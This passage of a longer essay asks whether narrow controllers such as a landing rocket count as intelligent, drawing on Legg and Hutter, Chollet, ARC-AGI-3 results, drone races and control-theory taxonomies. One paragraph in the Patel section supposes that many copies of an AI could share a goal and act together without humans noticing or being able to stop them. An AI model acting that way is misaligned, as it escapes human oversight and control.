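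They deliberately left resources out of the formula. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The formula does favor learning from little data, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

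### How the weights can reverse the ranking

A toy version has only four environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Landing a rocket is the third. A specialised lander scores 1 there and 0 elsewhere, while a generalist scores 0.4 everywhere:

Lander: 1/8 × 1 = 0.125

Generalist: (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) × 0.4 = 0.375

The generalist wins easily. If landing moves to first place, the lander's score rises to 0.5 while the generalist's stays at 0.375, so the lander wins even though neither machine has changed.

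This can happen in the real formula because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Most languages would need a long program to describe a rocket landing. A language with a built-in command for simulating one could do it in a few characters, which would give landing a large weight. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, the computer whose programs determine the lengths. Switching machines lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But even a few bits can matter a great deal, as two did in the toy case.

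Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected it to have little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the highest possible.

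One can invent an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives no more reward once it acts. One can then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it gets nearly all the weight. An unguided shell, which never acts, would then score about as well as any system could. With a different reference machine, AIXI, a theoretical agent that is the best possible on its own reference machine, scores close to zero.

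Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. One could require that programs for the chosen machine translate easily into programs for a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor itself, but agrees that performance in a wide range of environments is worth measuring.

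Leike and Hutter prove that if every environment a computer could simulate counts, no agent is at least as good as another in all of them and better in some. Whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that and punishes the alternative. Looking for an agent that is never worse than its rival is therefore not a way to avoid weights.

A judge therefore has to choose which tasks matter. This is less of a problem than it sounds. In the toy case, the lander wins only if landing has a weight of more than 0.375, and few people would give one task that much weight in a test of general ability. Someone buying a landing computer would reasonably give landing all the weight, but they would be testing the computer's fitness for a job rather than its general ability.

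### Chollet's efficiency in acquiring skills

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that adding up skills is the wrong way to measure intelligence, however one weights them, because developers can "buy" skill, for example by building in the answers. If an engineer works out how to solve an IQ test question and writes the method into a program, the intelligence is the engineer's, and the program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" of a written proof.

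The other way is to use more training data. A program that only looks up the most similar situation it has seen and repeats what worked can master any video game if it has enough recorded play. Chollet's example of a brittle skill is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

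Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

weighted by how much the judge values the task and averaged over a chosen range of tasks. To define the terms, Chollet takes the shortest program that does the task well:

- Priors are the share of that program's information that the system had at the start.
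- Experience is the relevant new information that the system gets from practice, as a proportion of the same program. A slow learner may need the same information several times, and each time counts.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that the system still has to work out for itself, given what it started with and the simplest method that succeeds in practice.

Suppose a system starts with 20 percent of what it needs to land a rocket, gets another 40 percent from practice and has to work out the remaining 40 percent. If its skill counts as 1, it scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.67. A slower learner whose experience adds up to 0.8 scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4. A finished landing controller starts with everything it needs, so its priors are 1 and its generalisation difficulty is 0. It scores 0/(1 + 0), or 0, however well it lands the rocket.

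The trained network that pointed the Würzburg satellite also scores zero, because it learned nothing in orbit. Chollet would treat the training program as the intelligent system and the network as its product, much as Kenton and colleagues did when they judged agency. The training program was probably not an efficient learner either, since it used more than a billion practice steps for one satellite.

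Chollet doesn't present this as the only true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning is all that people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence. That doubt is reasonable. Legg and Hutter had noted that definitions based on learning and those based on ability give different answers about whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn faster but the adult can do far more.

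### ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026

Chollet also designed a series of tests around this idea. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small interactive games without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Humans with no preparation solved all 135 games.

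The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 percent, so trying everything earns almost nothing. None of the leading models reached 1 percent in March, but scores rose quickly during the year.

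| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup | Score with its developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, discounts the 99.9 percent because of this difference. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed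 a special setup to reach 100 percent.

Whether a harness is fair depends on what it contains. Researchers gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a harness built by hand for one game. The Decoder reports that the model scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The engineers had worked out the strategy themselves, much as a rocket's engineers write its guidance law. Chollet rules out any harness that contains knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Letting a model remember its own reasoning gives it no information about the games, so the higher scores seem a fair measure of the whole system.

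By that measure, the best models now learn these games more efficiently than most people. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. It adds that ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games are limited, closed environments.

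The score also leaves out part of Chollet's formula, since it counts the experience a model gains during a game but not what it learned beforehand. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test of this kind would not be suitable for systems with much more built-in knowledge than humans are born with, and language models are trained on a large part of the internet. Developers can also train models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. The year's gains are still hard to explain by practice alone, since a model can't learn the rules of a game it has never seen by practicing on other games.

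### A general planner and an ordinary controller

Broad systems and narrow controllers can also be used together on one task. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover in real time. Drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory normally study images of the ground and send the rover a list of waypoints to follow.

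For these drives, Claude used images and slope data from orbit to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then wrote the waypoints in the rover's command language. The engineers ran the plan through a detailed simulation of the rover and made small changes. They made one of these because pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave them a better view of the sand beside a narrow passage. The rover's navigation software and motor controllers then drove it from one waypoint to the next.

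The planner was the part of the system that could handle many kinds of tasks. The same model writes software and answers letters, and it could plan a drive on Mars after engineers gave it material from their own experience. The controllers turned the wheels and corrected their movements, as they had for years when humans made the plans. Calling the whole rover intelligent or unintelligent would hide this difference between its parts. The same distinction applies to the landing rocket, because having a language model choose the landing site would make the mission more flexible without changing how the guidance computer steers.

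### Is breadth a difference in kind?

Chollet ranks systems by how general they are. The lowest level is for programs that face no uncertainty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game. Systems on the second level handle new cases of a known task, and those on the third handle a broad category of tasks, including situations their makers didn't foresee. Systems on the top level can handle entirely new kinds of task. The rocket belongs on the second level, because it has never flown in today's wind but its engineers knew there would be wind.

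On this view, even humans are specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when researchers asked them for the longest route instead, they did worse than a very simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb, but not live on the bottom of the ocean.

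Whether a system can learn new tasks itself is a better basis for claiming a difference in kind than how many tasks it can do. Suppose engineers put a landing computer, a thermostat, Stockfish and 97 other specialised programs in one box, with a switch that selects the right one. The box can do 100 tasks, but the engineers have to write another program for each new one. A language-model agent can often learn a new task from a description or a few attempts.

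But this ability also comes in degrees. The adaptive controller described earlier learns one number, the effect of its own commands. A table-based learner can learn any simple game, and the best models can work out the rules of a complicated one. The theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models doesn't give a threshold either, because the model it guarantees becomes more accurate gradually as the goals get longer. The gap between the rocket and a language-model agent is enormous, but there is no obvious point between them where intelligence begins.

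| System | What else it can do without redesign | What it learns from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | Nothing | Nothing |
| Thermostat | Hold another temperature | Nothing |
| Landing rocket | Land at another site | Nothing |
| Homing missile | Hit another target | Nothing |
| Chess program | Play from any chess position | Nothing during play |
| Language-model agent | Write software, plan a drive, play an unfamiliar game | Rules and methods, as long as it keeps a record of them |

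The second column has to list different tasks, not just different conditions for the same task. Chen (2026) objects in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that definitions based on adapting to many environments would count tardigrades as intelligent, because these tiny animals survive freezing and extreme pressure. But surviving in many conditions is still only one task, and so is landing a rocket in any weather.

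### The superb specialist

Stockfish is much closer to the rocket than to the language-model agent on a test of breadth. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. They note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers intervened.

Chollet explains why the result still seems odd. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, and we are used to treating good chess as a sign of intelligence. A chess program can play well without that ability. He thinks people who marvel at the program give it credit that belongs to the researchers who made it.

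This explains why chess is poor evidence of general intelligence, but it doesn't show that the program has no intelligence. Like Deep Blue, Stockfish finds moves that its programmers could not. A definition that ranks a simple table of past rewards above Deep Blue measures generality, and it would be clearer to call it that. Chen calls the underlying problem a "narrow-general dilemma", in which one has to decide whether solving many problems passably is more intelligent than solving a few perfectly. No calculation can settle this, because the answer depends on how much one values breadth compared with depth. Reporting the two separately would be more informative, with Stockfish getting a very high mark for depth and a very low one for breadth.

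Stockfish can only play chess, so anyone who says the rocket isn't AI because it can do only one thing must say the same of Stockfish or point to another difference between them.

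## Setting the system against rivals

Stockfish and the landing rocket can each do only one thing, but Stockfish does it against an opponent who is trying to stop it. The landing pad stays still, and the wind doesn't change direction to make the rocket miss. One proposed difference between AI and engineering is therefore that a system shows intelligence when it competes with something steering toward an incompatible outcome.

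### Two systems in one world

A reader of Yudkowsky's early posts stated the proposal precisely. Suppose system A has goal G, system B has goal H, and the two goals can't both come true. If A and B are put in the same world and it reliably ends up in G, then A has more optimisation power than B. This test avoids the main weakness of counting bits because it compares A with B instead of with blind chance, so nobody has to work out what would have happened without steering. The reader also thought that a complex and uncertain world would favour broad ability, because nobody could program every response in advance.

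A contest between rival systems can go wrong, as it does with two thermostats in one room. One runs a furnace to warm the room to 72°F, and the other runs a cooler to cool it to 64°F. The furnace can warm the room by 3°F an hour, and the cooler can cool it by 2°F an hour. Starting from 68°F, the room therefore warms by 1°F an hour and reaches 72°F after four hours. The furnace's thermostat wins every time, but the furnace would still win if someone swapped the two thermostats.

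A fairer version runs each contest twice, with the systems swapping sides, as chess players do when they take turns playing white. Suppose A reaches G in 90 percent of runs, and B reaches it in 80 percent after they swap. A has then won 90 percent of runs from the first side and 20 percent from the other, an average of 55 percent, so most of its first result came from its position. Swapping works only if each system can take over the other's goal and equipment, which few narrow machines can do.

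### Circular victories

To rank all systems on a single scale, it isn't enough for each pair to have a usual winner. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must also usually beat C. Three racing drones can break this rule even if they take no notice of each other:

- Drone A finishes in 16 seconds in 60 percent of its races and crashes in the rest.
- Drone B always finishes in 19 seconds.
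- Drone C finishes in 15 seconds in 40 percent of its races and in 22 seconds in the rest.

A beats B 60 percent of the time, and B beats C 60 percent of the time. C beats A in all of its fast races, and also when C is slow but A crashes, for a total of

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64

Chess ratings assume that this doesn't happen. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent should win with probability

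1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

if we ignore draws. Winning 60 percent of the time corresponds to a lead of 70 points, so A should be 70 points above B and 141 above C, after rounding. It should then beat C 69 percent of the time, but it actually wins 36 percent. No other ratings would fit all three results either.

One could instead rank the drones by their average results. C then comes first with 52 percent, followed by B with 50 and A with 48. But if another drone identical to B joins the competition, A rises to 52 percent and C falls to 48, which reverses the order even though none of the original drones has changed. This is the same difficulty as with Legg and Hutter's weights, except that a judge now has to choose rivals instead of tasks.

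Circles seem rare among strong chess players, which is why Elo ratings predict their results well. Circles are easier to find in war, where soldiers with a portable missile can shoot down a jet, the jet can destroy a tank, and the tank can overrun the soldiers.

### A missile against a pilot

The homing missile is a harder case for the rival test. It multiplies a few measurements together, yet it can defeat an aircraft flown by a person who can plan, bluff and learn.

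The mathematician Rufus Isaacs began studying contests like this at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. He treated pursuit as a game in which one player steers to minimize some quantity, such as the time until capture, and the other steers to maximize it. A solution gives each player a strategy that is the best reply to the other's.

In the simplest case, both players move on an open plain and can turn instantly. The evader should run directly away and the pursuer should run straight after it. If both do this, the outcome depends only on their speeds and the distance between them. A faster pursuer catches the evader in a time equal to that distance divided by the difference in their speeds. For example, if the evader is 100 metres ahead and runs at 5 metres per second, a pursuer running at 10 metres per second catches it in 20 seconds. If the evader is faster,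 the pursuer never catches it.

Turning ability complicates this. Isaacs's best-known example is the "homicidal chauffeur", a driver who tries to run over a pedestrian in an empty car park. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can change direction at once. If r is the distance at which the car hits the pedestrian, R is the radius of the car's tightest turn, and s is the pedestrian's speed as a fraction of the car's, the driver can always win if

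r/R > √(1 − s²) + s × arcsin(s) − 1

with the angle in radians. If the pedestrian is half as fast as the car, the right-hand side is 0.128. With r at 1 metre and R at 10 metres, r/R is only 0.1, and a pedestrian who sidesteps at the right moments can escape forever. With better steering that reduces R to 7 metres, r/R rises to 0.143 and the driver wins. Neither player has become any more intelligent.

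A missile also turns more widely than an aircraft, but it can still have enough acceleration to intercept one. At 1,000 metres per second and 30 times the acceleration of gravity (30 g), a missile's tightest turn has a radius of 3.4 kilometres, compared with about 1 kilometre for an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second and pulling 9 g. Against an aircraft in a steady turn, a missile using proportional navigation needs at most about N/(N − 2) times the aircraft's sideways acceleration, where N is the constant in its formula. With N = 4, that is twice as much, or 18 g, well within the missile's limit. The pilot can't turn much harder, because few people stay conscious for long above 9 g.

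The pilot's skill still matters, because the missile takes a moment to respond and a sharp turn just before impact can make it miss. A decoy may also draw it away. But a pilot who does everything right can lose to a faster missile that follows a simple rule. The pilot could probably learn to steer the missile by remote control, while the missile's formula would be useless for flying an aircraft to safety.

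### Wealth and office

Wealth and power, like speed and turning ability, can win a contest without intelligence. When Robin Hanson objected in 2008 that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, one reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence. A person can buy an iPhone designed by smart engineers instead of designing one. This answer explains where the intelligence behind the phone came from, but buying the phone doesn't make the buyer any smarter.

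Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world far more than Einstein can, only because he knows the password, not because of strength or social status. Conversely, a brilliant AI on a computer with no outside connection would lose every contest.

Yudkowsky's reply, that intelligence also requires efficiency, led to an argument about how to account for resources. Hanson thought that dividing results by resources made little sense, and proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky admitted that his division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably better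 designed. He also rejected using market prices to compare different resources, because somebody has to set the prices, and a society with stupid hedge funds will set them badly.

He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs would have no ranking, such as two chess programs where one might win when both have a second per move and the other when both have an hour. Hanson's production function handles this better than a single number, because it shows how well each program plays with any amount of time per move. But Yudkowsky pointed out that it is hard to apply to inputs such as memories and ideas, which can't be exchanged for one another the way hours of computing can.

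The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, raised Hanson's objection again. Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and added that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

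Patel argues that games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning. Real power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because his brain alone is the best optimiser on Earth. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, and people with a lot of that skill, such as physicists, don't run the world.

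Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

Readers replied that intelligence could still be a major cause of power. Someone with an IQ of 70 would be very unlikely to become president, even though presidents also need charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks. Suppose power depended equally on four unrelated traits, one of them intelligence. The correlation between intelligence and power would be 0.5, which is substantial, yet the most powerful person in a large country would rarely be the most intelligent. Patel's examples are all among the most powerful people, where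 this effect is strongest.

A longer reply concerned AI systems that can copy themselves. Human leaders need authority because the people they depend on have different abilities and goals. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI might share a goal and cooperate without anyone in authority. The copies could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and humans might not be able to stop them or even notice what they were doing. This is a good reason not to infer the limits of AI from the careers of physicists, provided the copies keep the same goal. But even if intelligence could produce power in this way, that wouldn't make power a good measure of intelligence.

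Stalin's case depends partly on what we count as part of the system. If we include the Soviet state, we are judging millions of people. To judge Stalin alone, we would have to ask how much another person could have achieved in the same office. His rise to power is better evidence of his ability than his rule is, because he started among rivals who also held high office and wanted the same position. But it is evidence of skill in party politics, not in a wide range of domains.

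### Racing drones against champions

Drone races come closer to a fair contest because both sides can fly similar machines. Human pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera.

Until recently, autonomous drones were far behind human pilots. At a yearly research competition, their top speed rose from 0.6 metres per second in 2016 to only 2.5 in 2019. *The Artificial Intelligence behind the winning entry* (De Wagter, 2021) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that won a larger contest in 2019, flying at up to 9.2 metres per second, but then lost to a professional human pilot, Gabriel Kocher.

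*SkyDreamer* (2025) credits Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich with the first defeat of human champions. Their drone, Swift, raced in 2022, and they published the results in 2023. It found its position using onboard cameras and motion sensors, and a network trained by reinforcement learning gave the same kind of commands as a human pilot. Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It lost four races after colliding with its opponent, four after hitting a gate and two because the human was faster.

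In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023), the same laboratory raced another learned controller, a neural network, against these pilots, who had a week to practise on the track. The network had the fastest laps, and its times varied much less. It had trained for only ten minutes, entirely in simulation. But a motion-capture system in the hall gave it its almost exact position, and it reacted with less delay than a person. It also flew a shorter path, closer to the edges of the gates, which Song and colleagues attribute partly to this precise information. Lap times alone therefore can't show how much of the network's advantage came from better steering and how much from better measurements.

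### Learned control against optimal control

Song and colleagues also compared the network with two controllers built from equations. One computed the fastest possible flight in advance, which took hours, and then tried to reach each point at the planned time. The other followed a path but chose its own timing, repeatedly recalculating its next moves during the flight. The table gives each controller's average lap time and the share of runs it completed.

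| Test | Fixed plan and timing | Fixed path, free timing | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation used in the design | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulation | No completed runs | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No completed runs | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The fixed plan was fastest when conditions matched the equations it was built on. It used the motors' full power at every moment, so the drone had no spare power for corrections when the real air or battery differed from those equations. Engineers can avoid crashes by planning with less thrust than the motors can deliver. In earlier work, a drone using this approach completed every run, but its lap time was 6.12 seconds.

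Song and colleagues then tested whether the network did better because it was a better optimiser or because it had a better objective. A network trained to follow the first controller's fixed plan followed it less closely than the controller did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. They also used the same training method with two objectives. A network trained to follow the plan failed in the realistic simulation, while one trained to make progress toward the next gate succeeded.

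The successful objective rewarded the drone at each step for

(previous distance to the gate) − (new distance to the gate) − (a small penalty for rotating quickly)

The objective also gave 10 points for finishing and took away 10 for a crash. If wind pushes a drone trained on this objective off course, it can take a new route to the gate, whereas a drone with a fixed plan tries to return to its planned position. The conventional methods couldn't use this objective because it isn't smooth or convex enough for them to solve in flight. The network therefore won because its designers could give it a goal closer to what they wanted, which is an advantage of the method but is little evidence of whether the finished network is intelligent.

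### The 2025 Abu Dhabi race

In April 2025, organisers in Abu Dhabi held a competition that removed the motion-capture advantage. Every autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and a set of motion sensors, and had to do all its computing on board. The track had 11 square gates, each 1.5 metres wide inside, and each race was two laps. The best autonomous drones then met the best human pilots in a knockout tournament.

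A drone from Delft won it. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) explain in *MonoRace* that one network found the gates in the camera image, other software worked out the drone's position, and a second network sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. The second network had three layers of 64 artificial neurons, the same as the one that turned the Würzburg satellite. It trained in simulations that varied the drone's properties, by up to 50 percent in some versions, so that it would cope with errors in the model of the drone. The drone reached 28 metres per second, or about 100 kilometres per hour.

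The drone recorded 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, while its human opponents recorded no time in either. It also won the final, in which neither side recorded a time. The two pilots it beat in the last two rounds, Killian and Yuki, had best times of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds in their other heats. The drone was clearly faster, but with so few races, luck in avoiding crashes also mattered. Humans won two other quarter-finals because the autonomous drones recorded no time.

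The team could choose how much risk to take. Its most cautious network took about 23 seconds but completed 88 percent of 43 flights. The network that won the separate time trial took about 17 seconds and completed five of seven flights. The imaginary drones with circular results also trade speed against safety, so the best controller for a tournament depends on the other entrants.

The Delft drone couldn't detect other drones, so it beat world champions without responding to anything they did. In the terms of the rival test, the two sides had incompatible goals, since only one could win, but the drone was only flying the course as fast as it could. In a race between four autonomous drones, it flew into a slower one while lapping it and came third. It also depended on the gates being rectangular, while human pilots adapt easily to other shapes.

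*On Your Own* (2025), from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, reports a later race that a human won in 5.04 seconds, against 5.60 for the autonomous drone.

### Language models chasing a spacecraft

MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs a contest in which the opponent does respond. Entrants write software to fly a spacecraft in Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly realistic orbital motion. In one type of mission, the software has to catch another spacecraft that is trying to get away. This is a pursuit game of the kind Isaacs studied, but orbital motion makes it less intuitive. For example, a pursuer that accelerates toward a target ahead of it in the same orbit moves into a higher orbit and eventually falls behind.

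Víctor Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues entered a language model in the competition and reported in 2024 that it had come second. Their program gave the model the positions and speeds of both spacecraft as text, and the model replied with commands for the thrusters. Second place is impressive for a model trained mainly to continue text, but the winner was a controller built for the job. The ranking is much more useful as a measure of how well each entry chases a spacecraft than as a measure of intelligence. If it measured intelligence, the winning controller would be more intelligent than a system that could also explain the rules of the contest, translate them into French and help to write a better controller.

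### What a win is evidence of

When a machine wins a contest, people often decide that the contest never required intelligence. Dubuque (1996), in *The Beauty of Chess is Skin Deep*, reproduces a message from the computer scientist Drew McDermott about the reaction to Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov. The New York Times had asked several well-known thinkers whether the machine was intelligent. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said it was, but most of the others concluded that chess needs no intelligence after all. McDermott himself had not expected the question to arise so soon. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling students a year before Deep Blue's victory that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans.

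When a machine wins a contest, it can be reasonable to conclude that the contest was easier than it looked. But if people conclude this after every defeat, no machine could ever pass the test. A judge should therefore decide beforehand what besides intelligence might explain a win, such as speed, strength, better sensors or a better starting position, and make these as equal as possible.

Allowing a rematch after the loser has had time to study the winner also helps. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, would have failed this test. Pilots who know how a missile steers can time their turns and decoys to evade it, and the missile will keep using the same formula until engineers replace it. Stockfish doesn't learn from its games either, but people have studied it for years and still lose, because it calculates a new response to whatever they try. Continuing to win against opponents who adapt is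 good evidence that a system can handle situations its makers did not foresee, at least within that contest.

| System | Possible rival | What mostly decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | A target that moves | How long the shell takes to arrive |
| Thermostat | Another thermostat that runs a cooler | Which machine is stronger |
| Landing rocket | None in normal use | Not applicable |
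| Homing missile | A pilot | Speed, turning ability and timing |
| Chess program | Another player | Quality of play, if both have equal time and computing power |
| Language-model agent | Another agent or a person | Skill at the task, but also its tools, money and access |

The rocket would have a rival if the crew of its landing platform tried to sail away. Landing would then be a pursuit game, and a computer that received the platform's position could keep calculating new paths until the rocket ran out of fuel. The computer would need no new abilities, so the platform's movement doesn't make it intelligent if it wasn't already.

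## Applying the definitions used by engineers and by law

Engineers and regulators have to classify machines like the landing computer even though nobody has settled what intelligence is. Engineers need names for their fields and methods, and regulators have to tell companies which products a law covers.

### Why control theory and AI became separate fields

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ask why AI and control theory are separate fields. Modern control theory, especially the branch that allows for random disturbances, aims to design systems that maximise an objective over time. Russell and Norvig think this roughly matches their view of AI, and they note that the founders of the two fields had close connections.

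Their explanation is that each group took on the problems that suited the mathematics it knew. Control theorists used calculus and matrix algebra, which work well for systems with a fixed set of continuous variables. AI researchers wanted to go beyond such systems, so they used logic and computation to work on language, vision and planning with symbols, which control theorists had no way to handle.

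Calculus works well for landing a rocket because small changes usually have small effects. A stage that is 101 metres up needs almost the same thrust as one 100 metres up. In chess, moving a pawn one square can turn a win into a loss, and there is no position with the pawn halfway between the two squares. Sentences are even harder to handle with calculus because they don't have a fixed number of parts.

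This explains the history well, but it doesn't give engineers a way to separate control theory from AI today. "Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control", a 1992 paper by Rich Sutton and two colleagues, puts a central method of AI inside control theory. Language models also mix the two traditions. AI researchers left calculus behind to study problems like language, but developers train language models by using calculus to adjust billions of continuous variables.

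### Intelligent control

Some control engineers have tried to say which of their own machines are intelligent. Stengel (1993), in *Toward Intelligent Flight Control*, divides the work of flying an aircraft into three layers, modelled on the human nervous system:

- Reflexive functions are fast, nearly automatic corrections, such as moving the elevator when the nose pitches up.
- Procedural functions are skilled routines, such as navigating and following a path.
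- Declarative functions are decisions, such as choosing goals, diagnosing failures and switching to another mode of control.

On a landing rocket, keeping the stage upright is reflexive and computing its path is procedural. Deciding to abandon the platform and land in the sea would be declarative. Stengel wrote that most guidance systems in service at the time were procedural. His example of a declarative system was AUTOCREW, a set of nine cooperating programs modelled on a Second World War bomber crew, which together had over 400 rules.

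Stengel applied the word "intelligent" to lower layers as well as the top one. He called the Apollo spacecraft's guidance system an early example of intelligent control in aerospace. He thought that even simple devices that feed an aircraft's pitch rate back to its elevator could count as the first intelligent systems to work without a human pilot. The layers are therefore useful for describing how much of a pilot's job a machine has taken over, but they don't separate intelligent machines from the rest.

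In the same year, the control engineering society of the IEEE, a professional body, set up a task force to define intelligent control and distinguish it from conventional control. An appendix to *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy*, a later paper by the engineer Panos Antsaklis and a colleague, summarises the findings. The task force defined intelligence in general as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, and accepted that even a thermostat would then have a low level of intelligence. Under its stricter definition, an intelligent control system achieves a high-level goal by itself although its specific goals, its model of the system or its control laws are incomplete, because the designers did not know them or because they changed unexpectedly.

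The paper defines autonomy as the ability to attain a set of goals under a set of uncertainties. Autonomy then comes in degrees, and an adaptive controller has more of it than a fixed one because it can cope with more uncertainty. This definition is probably more useful to engineers than a definition of intelligence, since they can list the goals and uncertainties and test the machine against them.

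The task force had predicted that people might soon call intelligent control just "control", much as they had come to call the "modern control" of the 1960s "conventional". Antsaklis and his colleague report that this happened. If "intelligent" mostly means "not yet routine", people can stop calling a machine intelligent even though the machine hasn't changed.

### A taxonomy with three scales

*Classifying Intelligence in Machines* (2020) gives controllers separate grades, from 0 to 4, for how much their designers leave unspecified about the goal, the environment and the controller itself.

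| Level | Goal | Environment | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed by the designer | Known exactly | Fixed |
| 1 | Given as a cost or reward | Known apart from small variations | Adjusts its own settings |
| 2 | Specific goals change to serve a fixed overall goal | Changes during operation | Copes with unknown faults in sensors or actuators |
| 3 | Abstract, such as photographing interesting events | Physics partly unknown | Changes its own structure |
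| 4 | Unknown at the start | Unknown | Designs itself from scratch |

Under the taxonomy, a controller doesn't need intelligence in a precisely known environment, where open-loop control is enough. For example, a rocket with perfect engines and a perfect map could land on an airless moon by following a timetable. Simple feedback controllers can deal with small variations, and they aren't necessarily intelligent either. A controller for a vehicle entering the Martian atmosphere reaches level 3 for environment. It combines a fast conventional loop with a slower neural network that adapts.

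A program that searches for the best temperature during an ethanol fermentation scores 1 for its goal and 0 for its environment and controller. The taxonomy still classes it as modestly intelligent because it optimises during operation and in response to the state of the process. The landing rocket's computer optimises the rocket's path in the same way, and would probably score 1 for its goal, 1 for its environment and 0 for its controller. A trained network whose designers gave it a reward, and which stays fixed in flight, would get the same scores, so this taxonomy gives no reason to call the network AI and the rocket's solver engineering.

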